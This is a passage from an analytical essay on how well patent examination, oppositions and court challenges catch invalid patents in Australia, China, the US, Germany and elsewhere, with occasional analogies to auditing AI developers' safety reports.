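### Australia's innovation patent

In 2001 Australia replaced its petty patent with the innovation patent. The office granted an innovation patent after checking its form, but the owner could not enforce the patent until an examiner had certified it. The innovation patent also lasted eight years instead of six and required less inventiveness.

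*The economic impact of innovation patents* (Johnson, Mitra-Kahn and colleagues, 2015), written for IP Australia, the patent office, linked the patent register to business records to test whether the system had benefited small firms. Applicants filed 663 petty patents in 2000, of which 357 became enforceable. After innovation patents replaced petty patents, filings roughly doubled to more than 1,300 a year on average, but the number that became enforceable peaked at 329, in 2012.

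Among small firms and private inventors, 74% filed one innovation patent and never filed another. For 83%, no patent ever became enforceable, and 78% let theirs lapse early rather than pay a renewal fee of $110 to $220. Owners of uncertified patents may never have asked for an examination, so these figures are not error rates. They do suggest that most of these people paid for something they had no use for. Johnson and colleagues put the regulatory cost to small firms and private inventors at more than $10 million a year.

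Competitors bore the rest of the cost. Someone who found an uncertified patent on a product like their own had to guess whether it would survive an examination, or pay a lawyer to assess it. The patent's owner usually had a better idea of its chances. Johnson and colleagues could not estimate this cost, but they thought it would offset the system's private value, which they put at no more than the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Large firms tended to receive most of that value.

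The study also found that firms that filed innovation patents were less likely to go out of business than those that didn't, but certification made no measurable difference to survival, and ordinary patents had a larger effect. Firms that file patents may already be healthier, so these results are weak evidence of what examination is worth.

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, later recommended abolishing the system. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, the commission found that the system encouraged "low-value patents" and that companies used them tactically in disputes to keep rivals out of a market. The patent office stopped taking new applications in August 2021. The rule against suing on an uncertified patent had prevented many bad lawsuits, but rivals still had to assess a patent's validity themselves while they waited to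 see whether its owner would ask for certification.

### China and the price of a certificate

WIPO's *Patents and utility models* counts 3.3 million utility model applications worldwide in 2024, about 3.2 million of them from applicants in China. China has granted utility models since 1985, and for most of that time it did not really test whether the invention was new or inventive.

Chinese firms filed this many applications because of government incentives as well as the easy rule. For years the authorities paid subsidies for patents and gave tax breaks to firms that held them, and many firms filed as much as they could. Yu (2026), in *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents*, describes the resulting "junk patents", as Chinese commentators call them. In an official survey, about 40% of utility models were not in use. Large companies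 could also use doubtful patents against smaller competitors, who often could not afford to have them cancelled.

The patent office issued rules against abnormal filings in 2007, broadened them in 2017 and tightened them again in 2021. Yu finds little sign that the earlier rounds worked. One reason is that examiners doing the preliminary check were not allowed to search the prior art until 2013, so they could hardly enforce a rule against obvious copies. The bigger reason is surely that filing was still profitable. The authorities then announced that they would reduce subsidies for granted patents every year and end them by 2025. A new rule that took effect on 20 January 2024 let examiners refuse a utility model that plainly lacked inventiveness.

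*CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (Wininger, 2026) reports that the office granted 1,461,369 utility models in 2025, 27% fewer than the 2,009,657 it granted in 2024. The dates fit badly with the new check as the cause, though Yu links the two. Wininger reports that grants had already fallen by 25% in 2023, before the check existed, and fell by only 4% in 2024, its first year. Asia IP's *Chinese utility model patents*, written by practitioners, also found that nearly a year after the check began, examiners were raising inventiveness in only a limited share of their objections.

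Applications followed a similar pattern. They were still growing in 2024, when applicants filed 3,184,652. In 2025, the year the subsidies were due to end, they fell by 17% to 2,649,201, according to China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*. Some applicants may not have applied because they expected a refusal, and the office was also pursuing "irregular" filings, which made up about 10% of all patent filings that year. Still, I think the planned end of the subsidies contributed to the fall.

 

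The Dutch office was as easy to satisfy as the Chinese one but got only about 2,300 applications a year. Chinese applicants filed millions because someone was paying for the certificates, whatever the inventions were worth. AI safety reports could attract the same behavior if, for example, a government gave contracts to any developer with a report on file, regardless of its contents.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

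In every one of these countries something else changed at about the same time as the rule on examination.

| Change | What happened to filings | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1836: examination begins | No clean comparison | Financial panic in 1837 |
| Japan, 1994: examination of utility models ends | Fell from 77,101 in 1993 to under 10,000 by 2000 | Term cut to six years; filings already falling |
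| Netherlands, 1995: examination ends | Held steady after an 80% fall | Inventors had moved to the EPO |
| South Korea, 1999: examination of utility models ends | Rose for a few years, then fell | Industry was moving to larger inventions |
| Australia, 2001: grant comes before examination | Roughly doubled | Lower threshold; longer term |
| South Korea, 2006: examination returns | Fell faster | Ordinary examination became quicker |
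| China, 2024: check for obvious lack of inventiveness | Fell by 17% in 2025 | Subsidies ending; action against irregular filings |

Fees, subsidies and the alternatives open to inventors seem to affect the number of applications more than examination does. If examination mattered most, filings should rise when it ends and fall when it returns. After examination ended, filings rose in Australia and briefly in Korea, collapsed in Japan and barely changed in the Netherlands.

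Timing can rule out some explanations. A check that began in 2024 did not cause a fall in 2023, and the Dutch office lost most of its applicants while it was still examining applications. Showing that a rule change caused what followed is much harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the change. A neighboring country that kept its old rule could serve as a comparison, but only if its fees and industries were changing in much the same way.

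The effect of examination on patent quality is even harder to measure. Measuring it would require putting random samples of patents from before and after a reform through the same test, which none of these studies did. Van Zonneveld had only patents from after the reform, and Johnson and colleagues could count certified patents but not the bad patents among the uncertified ones.

Governments' reasons for changing course are more consistent than the numbers. Ruggles, the Korean office and the Australian reviewers all complained that people were abusing unexamined rights, and the Dutch government wants to restore examination because its patents offer too little certainty. These are the views of reformers, and a government whose registration system works well has little reason to write a report about it. But the complaints come from very different economies, nearly two centuries apart, and the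 people harmed were usually buyers and competitors who could not tell a good patent from a bad one.

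## Experiments inside patent offices that examine

When a government changes its patent law, fees and industries are usually changing too, which makes the effect of the law hard to isolate. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing similar applications within one office, where some get more scrutiny than others at the same time and under the same law. At the US patent office (USPTO), the amount of scrutiny an application gets is close to random.

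Each application goes to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners working on the same kind of technology, and the unit's supervisor assigns it to one of them, usually at random. Supervisors sometimes make exceptions, for example when an examiner has a long backlog. But *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), by the law professors Frakes and Wasserman, reports that former supervisors said they do not judge an application's merits before assigning it. The folding pedal might therefore reach an examiner with plenty of time or one with very little. If hurried examiners grant more patents, differences in the inventions they receive are unlikely to be the reason.

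### Less time, more patents

An American examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application. That covers reading it, searching the prior art, writing objections, answering the applicant's replies and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. The office sets the time allowed by technology and by the examiner's pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and an examiner at grade 14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2. Each promotion cuts the time by 10 to 15%, presumably because senior examiners work faster. Apart from adding two hours per application in 2010, the office has barely changed the schedule since 1976.

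Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as their experiment. They obtained staff rosters under the Freedom of Information Act and matched them with about 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012. They followed some 9,000 examiners through their careers and compared each one with herself at an earlier grade, which removed the effect of permanent differences in strictness between examiners.

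The grant rate rose with every promotion. An examiner at grade 14 granted 18.6 percentage points more of her applications than she had at grade 7, or 10.3 points more after adjusting for years of experience. Both differences are large relative to the average grant rate of 68%. Lemley and Sampat (2009), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, had already found that experienced examiners grant more, but they had no data on promotions and could not separate the effect of experience from that of having less time per application. Frakes and Wasserman, who could separate the two, found that examiners eventually become stricter as they spend more years in the same grade. Examiners with nine or more years at grade 14 had a grant rate over 5 points lower than when they first reached that grade.

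Promotion also brings more pay and, at the top, more independence. Pay is easy to rule out as the cause of higher grant rates, because examiners keep getting raises within a grade while their grant rates fall. Independence is harder to rule out, because the last two promotions let an examiner sign off on decisions without a senior colleague. Grant rates also jumped at the earlier promotions, which leave formal supervision unchanged, but Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may relax informally. They reply that examiners cut back most on the slowest kind of work. To reject the pedal as obvious, an examiner has to find the leaflet with the spring latch, find the furniture catalogue, and explain why a professional would have combined them. By grade 14, the share of rejections based on obviousness had fallen 5 percentage points from an average of 45%.

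That reply is weaker than it looks, since a lazy examiner would also skip the slowest work. The pattern over time is better evidence. If lax supervision explained the results, supervisors would have to become more lenient at each promotion and then slowly become stricter, which seems unlikely. An examiner who needs a few years to adjust to a shorter time allowance would produce this pattern.

The evidence on searching is weaker. Frakes and Wasserman measured search effort by the share of a patent's prior art citations that came from the examiner rather than the applicant, which averaged 55%. The share fell by 5 percentage points between grades 7 and 14, but by only 2 after the adjustment for experience. The measure also covers only granted patents, and the mix of those patents changes as examiners grant more.

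Hurried patent examiners lean toward granting because US law presumes that an application meets the conditions for a patent, and an examiner who cannot explain why it fails must allow it. An allowance also needs almost no written justification. For most of the period, examiners earned work credits only for their first response and for closing the case, and allowing an application closes it. A safety audit would need a rule for what to report when time runs out. An auditor with half the test transcripts unread could report that the developer complied or that she was unable to tell, and the lack of time would favor the developer only under the first rule.

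Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time per application as grade 7 examiners get would lower the office's grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. This estimate does not establish whether the benefits would cover the cost of the extra hours.

### Whether the extra patents were bad ones

Hurried examiners' higher grant rate could mean that they approve bad patents or that unhurried examiners refuse good inventions. To find out which, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese offices, which have similar rules but spend more on each application. Of these, 44% were granted by both foreign offices. After adjustment for experience, a patent from a grade 14 examiner was 7 percentage points less likely to be granted by both than a patent from a grade 7 examiner.

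Suppose an examiner at grade 7 grants 60 of every 100 applications, and both foreign offices would approve half of those, or 30. At grade 14 she grants 70, but both foreign offices would approve only 43% of those, which is again about 30. On these round numbers, which are close to the estimates, hardly any of the ten extra patents would have passed both foreign offices.

That does not prove that the extra patents were invalid. Passing both foreign offices is a hard test that more than half of all patents in the sample failed, and inventors who file on three continents are not typical applicants. Frakes and Wasserman say only that the extra grants are "of a more questionable nature than the typical issuance".

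Later disputes over the patents support the same conclusion. In Frakes and Wasserman's *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, which covers 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017, applications that an examiner handled at grade 14 led to lawsuits 1.78 times as often as those at grade 7, and to formal reviews by the USPTO's own judges 3.55 times as often. Part of the increase comes from there being more patents to dispute, but grants rose by at most about a third, too little to explain a 78% rise in lawsuits. The reviews are better evidence of invalidity than the lawsuits, because the judges open one only if the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning, whereas an owner may sue over a valid patent. Reviews are also rare, at fewer than 400 a year, so the 3.55 figure is imprecise.

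### One invention at five offices

Inventions filed in several countries provide another kind of experiment, because different examiners judge the same invention. *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) covers 408,133 inventions whose owners applied between 2000 and 2006 to at least two of the five largest patent offices (the European, American, Japanese, South Korean and Chinese). It leaves out applications that the applicant split or merged along the way. The offices disagreed on 31% of the inventions.

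Two offices can disagree because one has a stricter standard or because somebody slipped. To separate these, de Rassenfosse and colleagues assume that each invention has a merit, *c*, which is the same everywhere, and that each office has its own standard, *τ*. An examiner grants the patent when

*c* ≥ *τ* + *a* + *e*

Here *a* stands for the office's regular habits, such as favoring local applicants, and *e* for chance, including the examiner's mood and reading of the law. Having more than a million decisions made it possible to estimate the merits and the standards together.

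With the Chinese standard set at 0, the American standard came out at 0.90, the Korean at 1.21, the European at 1.84 and the Japanese at 2.40. One unit is the standard deviation of *e*, so the gap of 1.5 between the United States and Japan is one and a half times the size of a typical error. Leaving habits aside, an invention with a merit of 2 should get a patent in the United States and fail in Japan, without either office making a mistake. The Japanese office would break its own standard by granting the patent, as would the American office by refusing it.

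| Office | Grants that another office refused | Grants refused elsewhere because this office's standard is lower | Grants that broke the office's own standard | Refusals that broke the office's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 21.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 15% |
| United States | 25.2% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 59% |
| South Korea | 25.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Japan | 13.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 8% |
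| China | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.2% | 73% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of each office's grants. The last is the share of each office's refusals in the sample that the team counted as wrongful.

Fewer than 10% of the patents granted by each office were weak, meaning the office had granted them against its own standard. For American, South Korean and Chinese grants that another office refused, a lenient standard explained more of the disagreement than errors by any of the offices did. The two explained about equal shares for European grants, and errors explained most of the disagreement for Japanese grants. De Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that examiners make few errors in most places, so better examination would help only a little.

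Frakes and Wasserman estimate that more time would remove a fifth of American grants, while de Rassenfosse and colleagues class only 1.2% as mistakes, probably because the two teams count different things. De Rassenfosse and colleagues infer the American standard from what American examiners do on average, and on average those examiners are short of time. If haste makes the whole office more permissive, it appears in their figures as a low standard, which accounts for 19.2% of American grants. The closeness of that figure to a fifth is partly luck, because the samples differ. Still, a government may be able to raise its standard just by paying for more hours, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues' pessimism about better examination doesn't follow.

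An office with a low enough standard can hardly make a wrongful acceptance. The Dutch office, which never refuses an application on its merits, would make none. The same applies to an Illinois auditor, who checks a developer only against the developer's own framework.

The estimates are also sensitive to the method. In an earlier version, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster (2016) put weak patents at 2 to 6% of grants, with the United States at 4.0%. That version assumed that each office made as many wrongful grants as wrongful refusals, which there is no particular reason to expect. Neither version can detect a mistake that every office made, such as missing the same forgotten leaflet. The offices' decisions are also not fully independent. In the 2016 version, the last of five offices to decide was about 24 percentage points less likely to grant than the first. Later offices may have been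 able to use prior art that earlier ones had found, or refusals may take longer than grants.

### Refusing good applications

In these data, the American office made 16,638 wrongful refusals and 3,674 wrongful acceptances, although wrongful refusals get less attention than bad patents. By the office's own standard, 59% of its refusals were wrong. When an office's standard is so low that nearly every application meets it, few applications deserve refusal, so most refusals are mistakes. Japan's standard is high, so a refusal there is much better evidence that something was wrong with the application.

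An older study of 34,000 inventions from the 1990s, which de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster cite, used later citations of a patent as a sign of its merit. By that measure, offices wrongly granted 9.8% of the patents and wrongly refused 6.1%.

The true number of wrongful refusals may be higher, because the team's method treats an office's habits as part of its standard. In the 2016 version, local applicants were up to 17.5 percentage points more likely to get a patent than foreign ones. The cause may be prejudice, or companies may fight harder and know the rules better at home. If it is prejudice, the refusals it causes are wrongful in any ordinary sense, but the method counts them as correct.

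A refusal in the United States is seldom final. Wasserman (2019) told a Senate subcommittee in *Promoting the Useful Arts* that a rejected applicant can always file again, and that repeat filings made up over 40% of the patent office's backlog. A good invention that an examiner wrongly refuses will therefore often get its patent later, after more fees and a longer wait, and the repeat filings delay other applications too.

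Time pressure on examiners doesn't seem to add many wrongful rejections. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, applicants are no more likely to appeal rejections by time-pressed examiners than other rejections. This is weak evidence, since applicants who can refile have less reason to appeal.

### What examiners do with the applicant's own evidence

An auditor of an AI developer would begin with documents that the developer wrote. Patent examiners are in a similar position, because American applicants must disclose any prior art they know of that bears on whether they deserve the patent. The law assumes that examiners use it. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010) tested this assumption in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* by reviewing examiners' work in over a thousand cases. To their surprise, they found that examiners "effectively ignore almost all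 applicant-submitted art" and rely almost entirely on what they find themselves. IPWatchdog's *The Value of Hidden Citations in Patent Evaluation* (2017) reports that in 2012 examiners used only 3% of applicants' citations in a rejection.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. An engineer who knows about the spring latch will list the leaflet and write her claim to cover only magnetic latches, so the examiner has no reason to raise the leaflet against her. The furniture catalogue she has never heard of, or knows about and left out, could still defeat her patent.

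The result still matters for the courts, which require clear and convincing evidence to overturn a patent, partly because an expert office has already considered it. Cotropia and colleagues question whether this deference is justified when examiners ignore most of the file.

A patent examiner finds damaging evidence by searching public literature that the applicant does not control, but most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model sits on the developer's own servers. An auditor who gets only the 200 weapons-planning problems and the 12 solved ones cannot search for other evidence. She needs the right to run problems she chooses, or at least to pick which records to open.

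### An office that earns more when it grants

Since 1991 the USPTO has been funded by fees, and it collects most of them only if it grants the patent. Wasserman told the Senate that in 2016 examining an application cost about $4,200 on average, but a large company paid $1,600 for it. If the office refused the application, it lost about $2,600. If it granted the patent, it collected another $1,510 at once and up to $12,600 in renewal fees over the next eleven and a half years. Wasserman knew of no other federal agency whose main decisions had such an effect on its budget, and noted that the Food and Drug Administration gets no bonus for approving a drug.

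To test whether this affects decisions, she and Frakes studied 4.7 million applications over roughly twenty years. They compared two groups of applicants, because the quality of applications also varies between lean years and good ones. The first group brings the office little money, since it consists of small firms, which pay half the fees, and applicants in technologies where owners usually let their patents lapse. The second group, large companies and applicants in technologies where owners tend to renew, brings in much more. A change in the general quality of applications should move both groups' grant rates together, but when fees fell short of costs, the office granted notably more to the profitable group. In a later study they found that a growing backlog of repeat applications had a similar effect when money was tight.

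The evidence comes from researchers who were asking Congress to change the fees, but the research design is good, and it is hard to think of a reason other than fees why large companies would do better just when the office is short of money. It is less clear how a budget shortfall affects examiners' decisions, and examiners may not have meant to favor anyone.

The effect seems to appear only when the office is short of money, so a well-funded examiner might not be swayed by fees. An auditing firm that depends on a few developers for its income could feel the same pressure, even if, as in Illinois, its fee cannot depend on what it finds. Wasserman proposes that the patent office charge the full cost of examination at the start and abolish the fee for issuing a patent. Owners would still pay renewal fees, because these lead them to drop patents they don't value, but the money would no longer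 fund the office.

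## What opposition proceedings and court cases show

Courts seem better placed than examiners to find a patent's flaws. A rival sued over a patent has good reason to look for a forgotten leaflet that a hurried examiner may have missed, and a court hears both sides, whereas an examiner hears only the applicant. Courts strike down a large share of the patents on which they rule, but that share is a poor measure of examiners' work because the parties to a dispute decide whether it reaches a judge.

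### Rates in six countries

The table covers patents whose validity a court decided. *Why most patents are invalid* (Henkel and Zischka, 2014) collected most of the figures from earlier studies. The German figures come from Hess, Müller-Stoy and Wintermeier (2014), *Are Patents merely „Paper Tigers“?*, and Hütt and Wuttke (2025), *UPC Fact Check*. All five worked at the same Munich patent law firm. Chien's *Comparative Patent Quality* takes the lowest American figure from a study published in 2014.

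| Country | Court | Years | Invalidated | Counts partial invalidation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Patent Court | 2010–13 | 79% | Yes (44% wholly invalid) |
| Germany | Federal Patent Court | 2019–24 | About 85% | Yes (51% wholly invalid) |
| United States | Courts | 1989–96 | 46% | Unclear |
| United States | Federal Circuit (patent appeals) | 2003–09 | 60% | Unclear |
| United States | Courts | Study of 2014 | 42% | Yes |
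| United Kingdom | First instance | 2000–08 | About 50% | Yes |
| Japan | District courts | Study of 2012 | 73% | Unclear |
| Australia | First and second instance | 1997–2003 | 53% | Yes |
| France | First instance, Paris | 2000–09 | 27% | Unclear |

Partial invalidation means the judge narrows the patent instead of cancelling it. An engineer who had claimed every folding pedal with a magnetic latch might keep only a claim to one shape of latch. That claim could still stop an exact copy, or it could be nearly worthless. A 2015 panel of judges and lawyers, reported by BARDEHLE PAGENBERG, the firm where Hess and colleagues worked, warned against combining full and partial invalidations into a single failure figure. In a summary of their finished study, Henkel and Zischka (2015) count half of the partial invalidations as defeats for the owner, which gives a defeat rate of 62% for Germany in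 2010–12 instead of the 78% found by counting all of them.

First-instance revocation rates also overstate how many patents are ultimately revoked. BARDEHLE PAGENBERG's *Current revocation rates in German patent nullity proceedings* (2021) reports that in 2018–20 the German appeal court changed about 46% of the judgments it reviewed, and that about 83% of those changes favored the patent owner. King defines a correct decision as the ruling a court would make after a comprehensive review, but that definition is hard to apply when two specialized courts disagree this often.

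The differences between countries are weak evidence about examiners, because the EPO grants patents that take effect in France, Germany and Britain. About three quarters of the patents in the German judgments of 2010–13 came from the EPO, and the court invalidated them about as often as patents from the German office. The Unified Patent Court, a new court that hears European patent disputes for a group of EU countries, left 38% of patents as granted in 58 cases counted by Hütt and Wuttke, compared with 14% for the German court in 2019–24. Much of that gap must come from the judges, the procedure and the choice of cases.

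### The German suspension of 1949

After the Second World War, the German patent office had lost much of its trained staff, so a law of 8 July 1949 suspended most examination of new applications, including the test of novelty. Examination resumed for applications filed from 1952.

Hess and colleagues reprint Liedel's count of about 120 invalidity suits that reached the appeal court between 1963 and 1971. The Federal Patent Court had wholly invalidated 46% of the patents in these suits and partly invalidated 25%. Hess and colleagues suggest the 1949 law is one reason the total is so high, because some of these patents had probably gone through no examination or only a makeshift one. They add that the rate fell slightly in the later years, when fewer such patents would have remained. But Liedel's table has at most about two dozen suits in any year, so the slight fall could easily be chance.

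If a lack of examination had caused the high invalidation rate, the rate should have fallen once all the disputed patents had gone through full examination. Hess and colleagues reviewed 392 judgments from 2010 to 2013 and found that the court had invalidated 79% of the patents, 44% wholly and 35% partly. The 2021 survey again found a rate of about 80%, in 221 judgments from 2018 to 2020.

Part of the increase came from software and telecommunications, where the court wholly or partly invalidated 88% of 143 patents in 2010–13. The rate in all other fields combined was 74%, not much above Liedel's 71%. The samples also differ, because Liedel's includes only suits that were appealed. Even so, the rate for examined patents was at least as high as the one Hess and colleagues tried to explain by a lack of examination.

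The court's rate does not show that examination achieved nothing, because it covers only the about 1% of German patents that ever face an invalidity suit. To learn what the suspension did, a researcher would need the share of bad patents in the whole register before, during and after it, and nobody measured that.

### How two registers can give the same rate

*Fallacy Dispelled* (2025), an opinion piece on IPWatchdog, uses a theory by George Priest and Benjamin Klein to explain the difficulty. According to the theory, two sides that expect the same result do better to settle and save the legal fees, so the disputes that reach judgment are mostly close calls that each side thinks it can win.

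Suppose an examining office and a registration-only office have each granted 1,000 patents, of which 100 are invalid at the first and 600 at the second. When a patent is plainly invalid, the rival shows the owner the evidence and the owner backs down. When it is plainly valid, the rival buys a licence or redesigns the product. Only disputes over patents whose validity is unclear reach a judge.

| | Examined register | Unexamined register |
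|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad patents | 100 (10%) | 600 (60%) |
| Close calls that reach judgment | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, struck down | 8 | 24 |
| Court invalidation rate | 80% | 80% |

The unexamined register has six times as many bad patents, yet the court strikes down 80% of the patents it judges from each register. In this example, examination mainly removed plainly bad patents, which would not have reached a judge anyway. The unexamined register produces three times as many judgments, but a researcher could not rely on that number either, because it also depends on how much a lawsuit costs and how large the market is.

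In theory, if every case were an even contest, courts would strike down about half of the patents. British and Australian courts strike down roughly that share, but German courts strike down much more. One possible reason is that a German owner can win an injunction before anyone rules on validity, which makes it worth suing over a doubtful patent.

### Patents that nobody challenged

Henkel and Zischka estimated how often the Federal Patent Court would invalidate a randomly chosen German patent if someone challenged it. They interviewed 15 judges, lawyers and patent attorneys, surveyed 320 practitioners, and analyzed every judgment the court made on validity from 2010 to 2012. Based on how outcomes varied with the patents and the parties, they predicted that the court would invalidate 47% of such patents wholly and 82% wholly or partly, compared with 45% and 78% of the patents it judged.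 The published version, *How many patents are truly valid?* (2019), also estimates that invalidation rates for random patents are in the same range as those for judged ones.

Random patents may not do better, even though rivals have more reason to attack weak ones. Henkel points out that fewer than half of the suits end in a decision, and that those that do involve stronger patents. Owners of weak patents have a strong reason to settle.

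Other practitioners read the German figures differently. The patent attorney Aloys Hüttermann, whose argument appears in IPKat's *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016), notes that only about half of the defendants in infringement suits attack the patent. He treats the rest as accepting that it is valid. If the court upholds 20% of the attacked patents, about 60% of litigated patents are valid. But a defendant may also leave a patent unchallenged because a second lawsuit costs too much, and a study of German court files, described below, found that small firms are less likely to attack. Hüttermann's 60% is therefore probably too high.

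Henkel and Zischka's estimate extends a pattern found in about 300 judgments to patents that nobody took to court, which may differ in ways the records don't capture. The survey cannot fully correct for this, because patent lawyers know disputed patents best. The estimate also assumes a challenger willing to pay for a thorough search. There is no matching figure for the German patents of 1949–51, so the estimate cannot show how much worse the register would be without examination.

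Missed prior art helps explain why de Rassenfosse and colleagues, comparing five patent offices, found so few grants that broke the granting office's own standard. Henkel and Zischka name incomplete searches for prior art as the main cause of invalid patents. If all five offices missed the same leaflet, the comparison would not detect the error, but the leaflet could still decide a lawsuit. According to the Munich panel, an examiner has less than a day to search, while the challenger in an important case spends with little regard for cost. In Henkel and Zischka's data, larger challengers were more likely to get a patent wholly invalidated, which is consistent with better-funded challengers searching more thoroughly.

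### Opposition in Europe and re-examination in America

Court challenges can take a long time, which is a reason not to rely on them in place of examiners, even if they find what examiners miss. Chien describes a patent on depositing checks by sending images of them, which the American office granted in 2000. Its owner, a company with two employees, sued dozens of banks and had collected $350 million in licensing fees by the time a panel of judges at the patent office revoked the patent in 2015.

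European opposition is meant to catch such patents earlier and more cheaply. For a long time the nearest American equivalent was re-examination, in which the patent office reviewed a patent again on request. The owner could argue with the examiner, but the person who requested the review was largely shut out. A version introduced in 1999 gave challengers a bigger part, but it had such serious drawbacks for them that they seldom used it.

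Graham and Harhoff (2006), in *Can Post-Grant Reviews Improve Patent System Design?*, compared American re-examination with European opposition. Re-examination reached only 0.3% of the American patents granted between 1991 and 1998, and patent owners themselves requested more than half of those re-examinations. At the EPO, rivals opposed about 7% of ordinary patents in the study. According to Chien, though, both procedures amended or cancelled 60–65% of the patents that went through them and revoked 25–30% entirely. The European procedure removed more bad patents because far more people used it.

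Graham and Harhoff also traced the European counterparts of American patents that had ended up in court. The EPO's examiners were more likely to grant these than the counterparts of other patents, so examination did not screen out inventions that would later be disputed. But rivals opposed about 20% of them, three times the usual rate. Competitors seem to know which patents matter when examiners do not. This is the best evidence that a later challenge adds something examination cannot, though every patent in the study had passed examination too.

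Examination and opposition can also weaken each other. Members of the Munich panel observed that an examiner in doubt may grant a patent because a refusal takes more justification and someone can always oppose the patent later. If no rival then opposes it, nobody has resolved the doubt.

### American review since 2012

In 2012 the United States introduced inter partes review, in which a challenger argues against a patent before the patent office's own judges. The office first decides whether to accept the petition, and the judges then have about a year to rule.

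USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026) covers the 875 petitions that ended between October 2025 and March 2026, including a few under a related procedure called post-grant review. The office refused to take up 458 of them (52%), 111 settled, and 244 reached a final decision. Judges struck down all the disputed claims in 149 of these decisions and some of the claims in 46, so challengers won at least in part in 80% of final decisions, or 22% of all petitions.

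The patent office now accepts a much smaller share of petitions to challenge patents. It accepted 68% in fiscal 2024 and 50% in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *PTAB statistics through two months of FY 2026*. Figures by technology in the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026) add up to 314 acceptances in 823 decisions, or 38%, from October 2025 to June 2026. Filings have also fallen, from 1,433 petitions in fiscal 2025 to 161 in the first two months of fiscal 2026, a pace of fewer than 1,000 a year.

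The office had started refusing many petitions for reasons other than their merits, although Congress had not changed the law. In October 2025 its director, John Squires, took over from the judges the decision on which petitions to accept. According to a November 2026 memorandum, *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026), the office refused about 60% of petitions on such grounds in June 2025 and 15% in September 2026. Since 16 November the judges have again decided whether a petition is strong enough, but the director still screens petitions first. A country that relied only on later challenges would therefore depend on whoever decides which challenges are heard.

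One argument for restricting access to these challenges is that repeated petitions can wear down the owner of a good patent, especially a small company, because an owner who defeats one challenger has to start again with the next. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), slides from a group that campaigns for stronger patents, cites patent office figures showing that 54% of petitions were one of several against the same patent and 35% followed an earlier petition.

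The slides also cite a patent office figure that more than 80% of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the same challenger disputes the patent's validity. C4IP treats this as wasteful duplication. The figure also suggests that few people challenge a patent until its owner has sued them.

### Why rivals leave bad patents alone

Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges explained in 2004 why rivals challenge too few patents. As Graham and Harhoff summarize the argument, a ruling that a patent is invalid frees every competitor, including those who paid nothing for the lawsuit. Each therefore prefers to wait for another to sue.

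Suppose five companies would each pay $2 million in royalties over the life of a doubtful patent. A challenge costs $4 million and has a 60% chance of success. Together the companies could expect to save $6 million (60% of $10 million), so the challenge is worth making. A single company can expect to save only $1.2 million, so it will not bring the challenge alone.

Farrell and Merges also pointed out that companies can pass royalties on to their customers. All five can raise their prices if they all pay the same royalty. If customers end up paying three quarters of it, the expected saving for the whole group is only $1.5 million, and even a perfectly organized industry would not challenge the patent. The customers would gain most from a challenge, but none of them has enough at stake to bring one. The owner stands to lose $10 million and can afford to outspend any one challenger, or to offer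 the most determined one a cheap licence.

Opposition reduces the free-rider problem by making a challenge cheaper, but those who don't pay for the challenge still benefit from it. The harm from an inadequate AI safety report would spread even more widely, and the American state laws don't let an injured person sue over a violation.

### Enforcing a patent before anyone decides whether it is valid

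In Britain or the United States, a company accused of infringement can argue in the same case that the patent is invalid. In Germany it has to bring a separate action. Regional courts decide on infringement and presume that the patent is valid, while the Federal Patent Court, or the patent office in an opposition, decides on validity. A regional court can wait for that decision, but does so only if it thinks the patent is very likely to be found invalid. Its judges seldom have technical training and usually have to guess how likely that is.

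Cremers, Gaessler and colleagues (2014), in *Invalid but Infringed?*, collected case files for 2000 to 2008 from the three busiest regional courts, which cover about 80% of German infringement suits. In 1,154 cases, an infringement suit ran in parallel with a challenge to the patent and ended first. Half of these suits settled. In 142 (12.3%), the court found infringement of a patent that later turned out to be wholly or partly invalid, and in only 75 did it find infringement of a patent that survived the challenge intact.

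The typical owner could enforce the faulty patent for 13.5 months before the Federal Patent Court ruled on it, or 33.5 months if the challenge was an opposition. The gap may have shrunk since a 2009 reform, which postdates these figures and required the court to give an early opinion on validity. Not every owner enforced the patent during the gap, and some of the rulings changed on appeal, but both rulings became final in 62 of the 142 cases.

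The 12.3% is probably too low, because some defendants never challenged a bad patent. After adjusting for the type of patent and case, Cremers and colleagues found that medium-sized and large firms were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the smallest firms to bring a validity action. Some lawyers defend the German split by arguing that the extra cost discourages hopeless challenges. The cost also seems to discourage challengers who are short of money, whatever the merits of their case.

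Firms caught this way filed more oppositions in the following year than similar firms that had not been, presumably to remove threatening patents before anyone could sue over them. A defendant can get compensation when the patent is invalidated, but it cannot repair every loss. In December 2007 the Düsseldorf court ordered iC-Haus, a medium-sized German company, to disclose sensitive business and financial information while an opposition to the patent was still pending. The EPO invalidated the patent years later.

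## Audits of the trademark register

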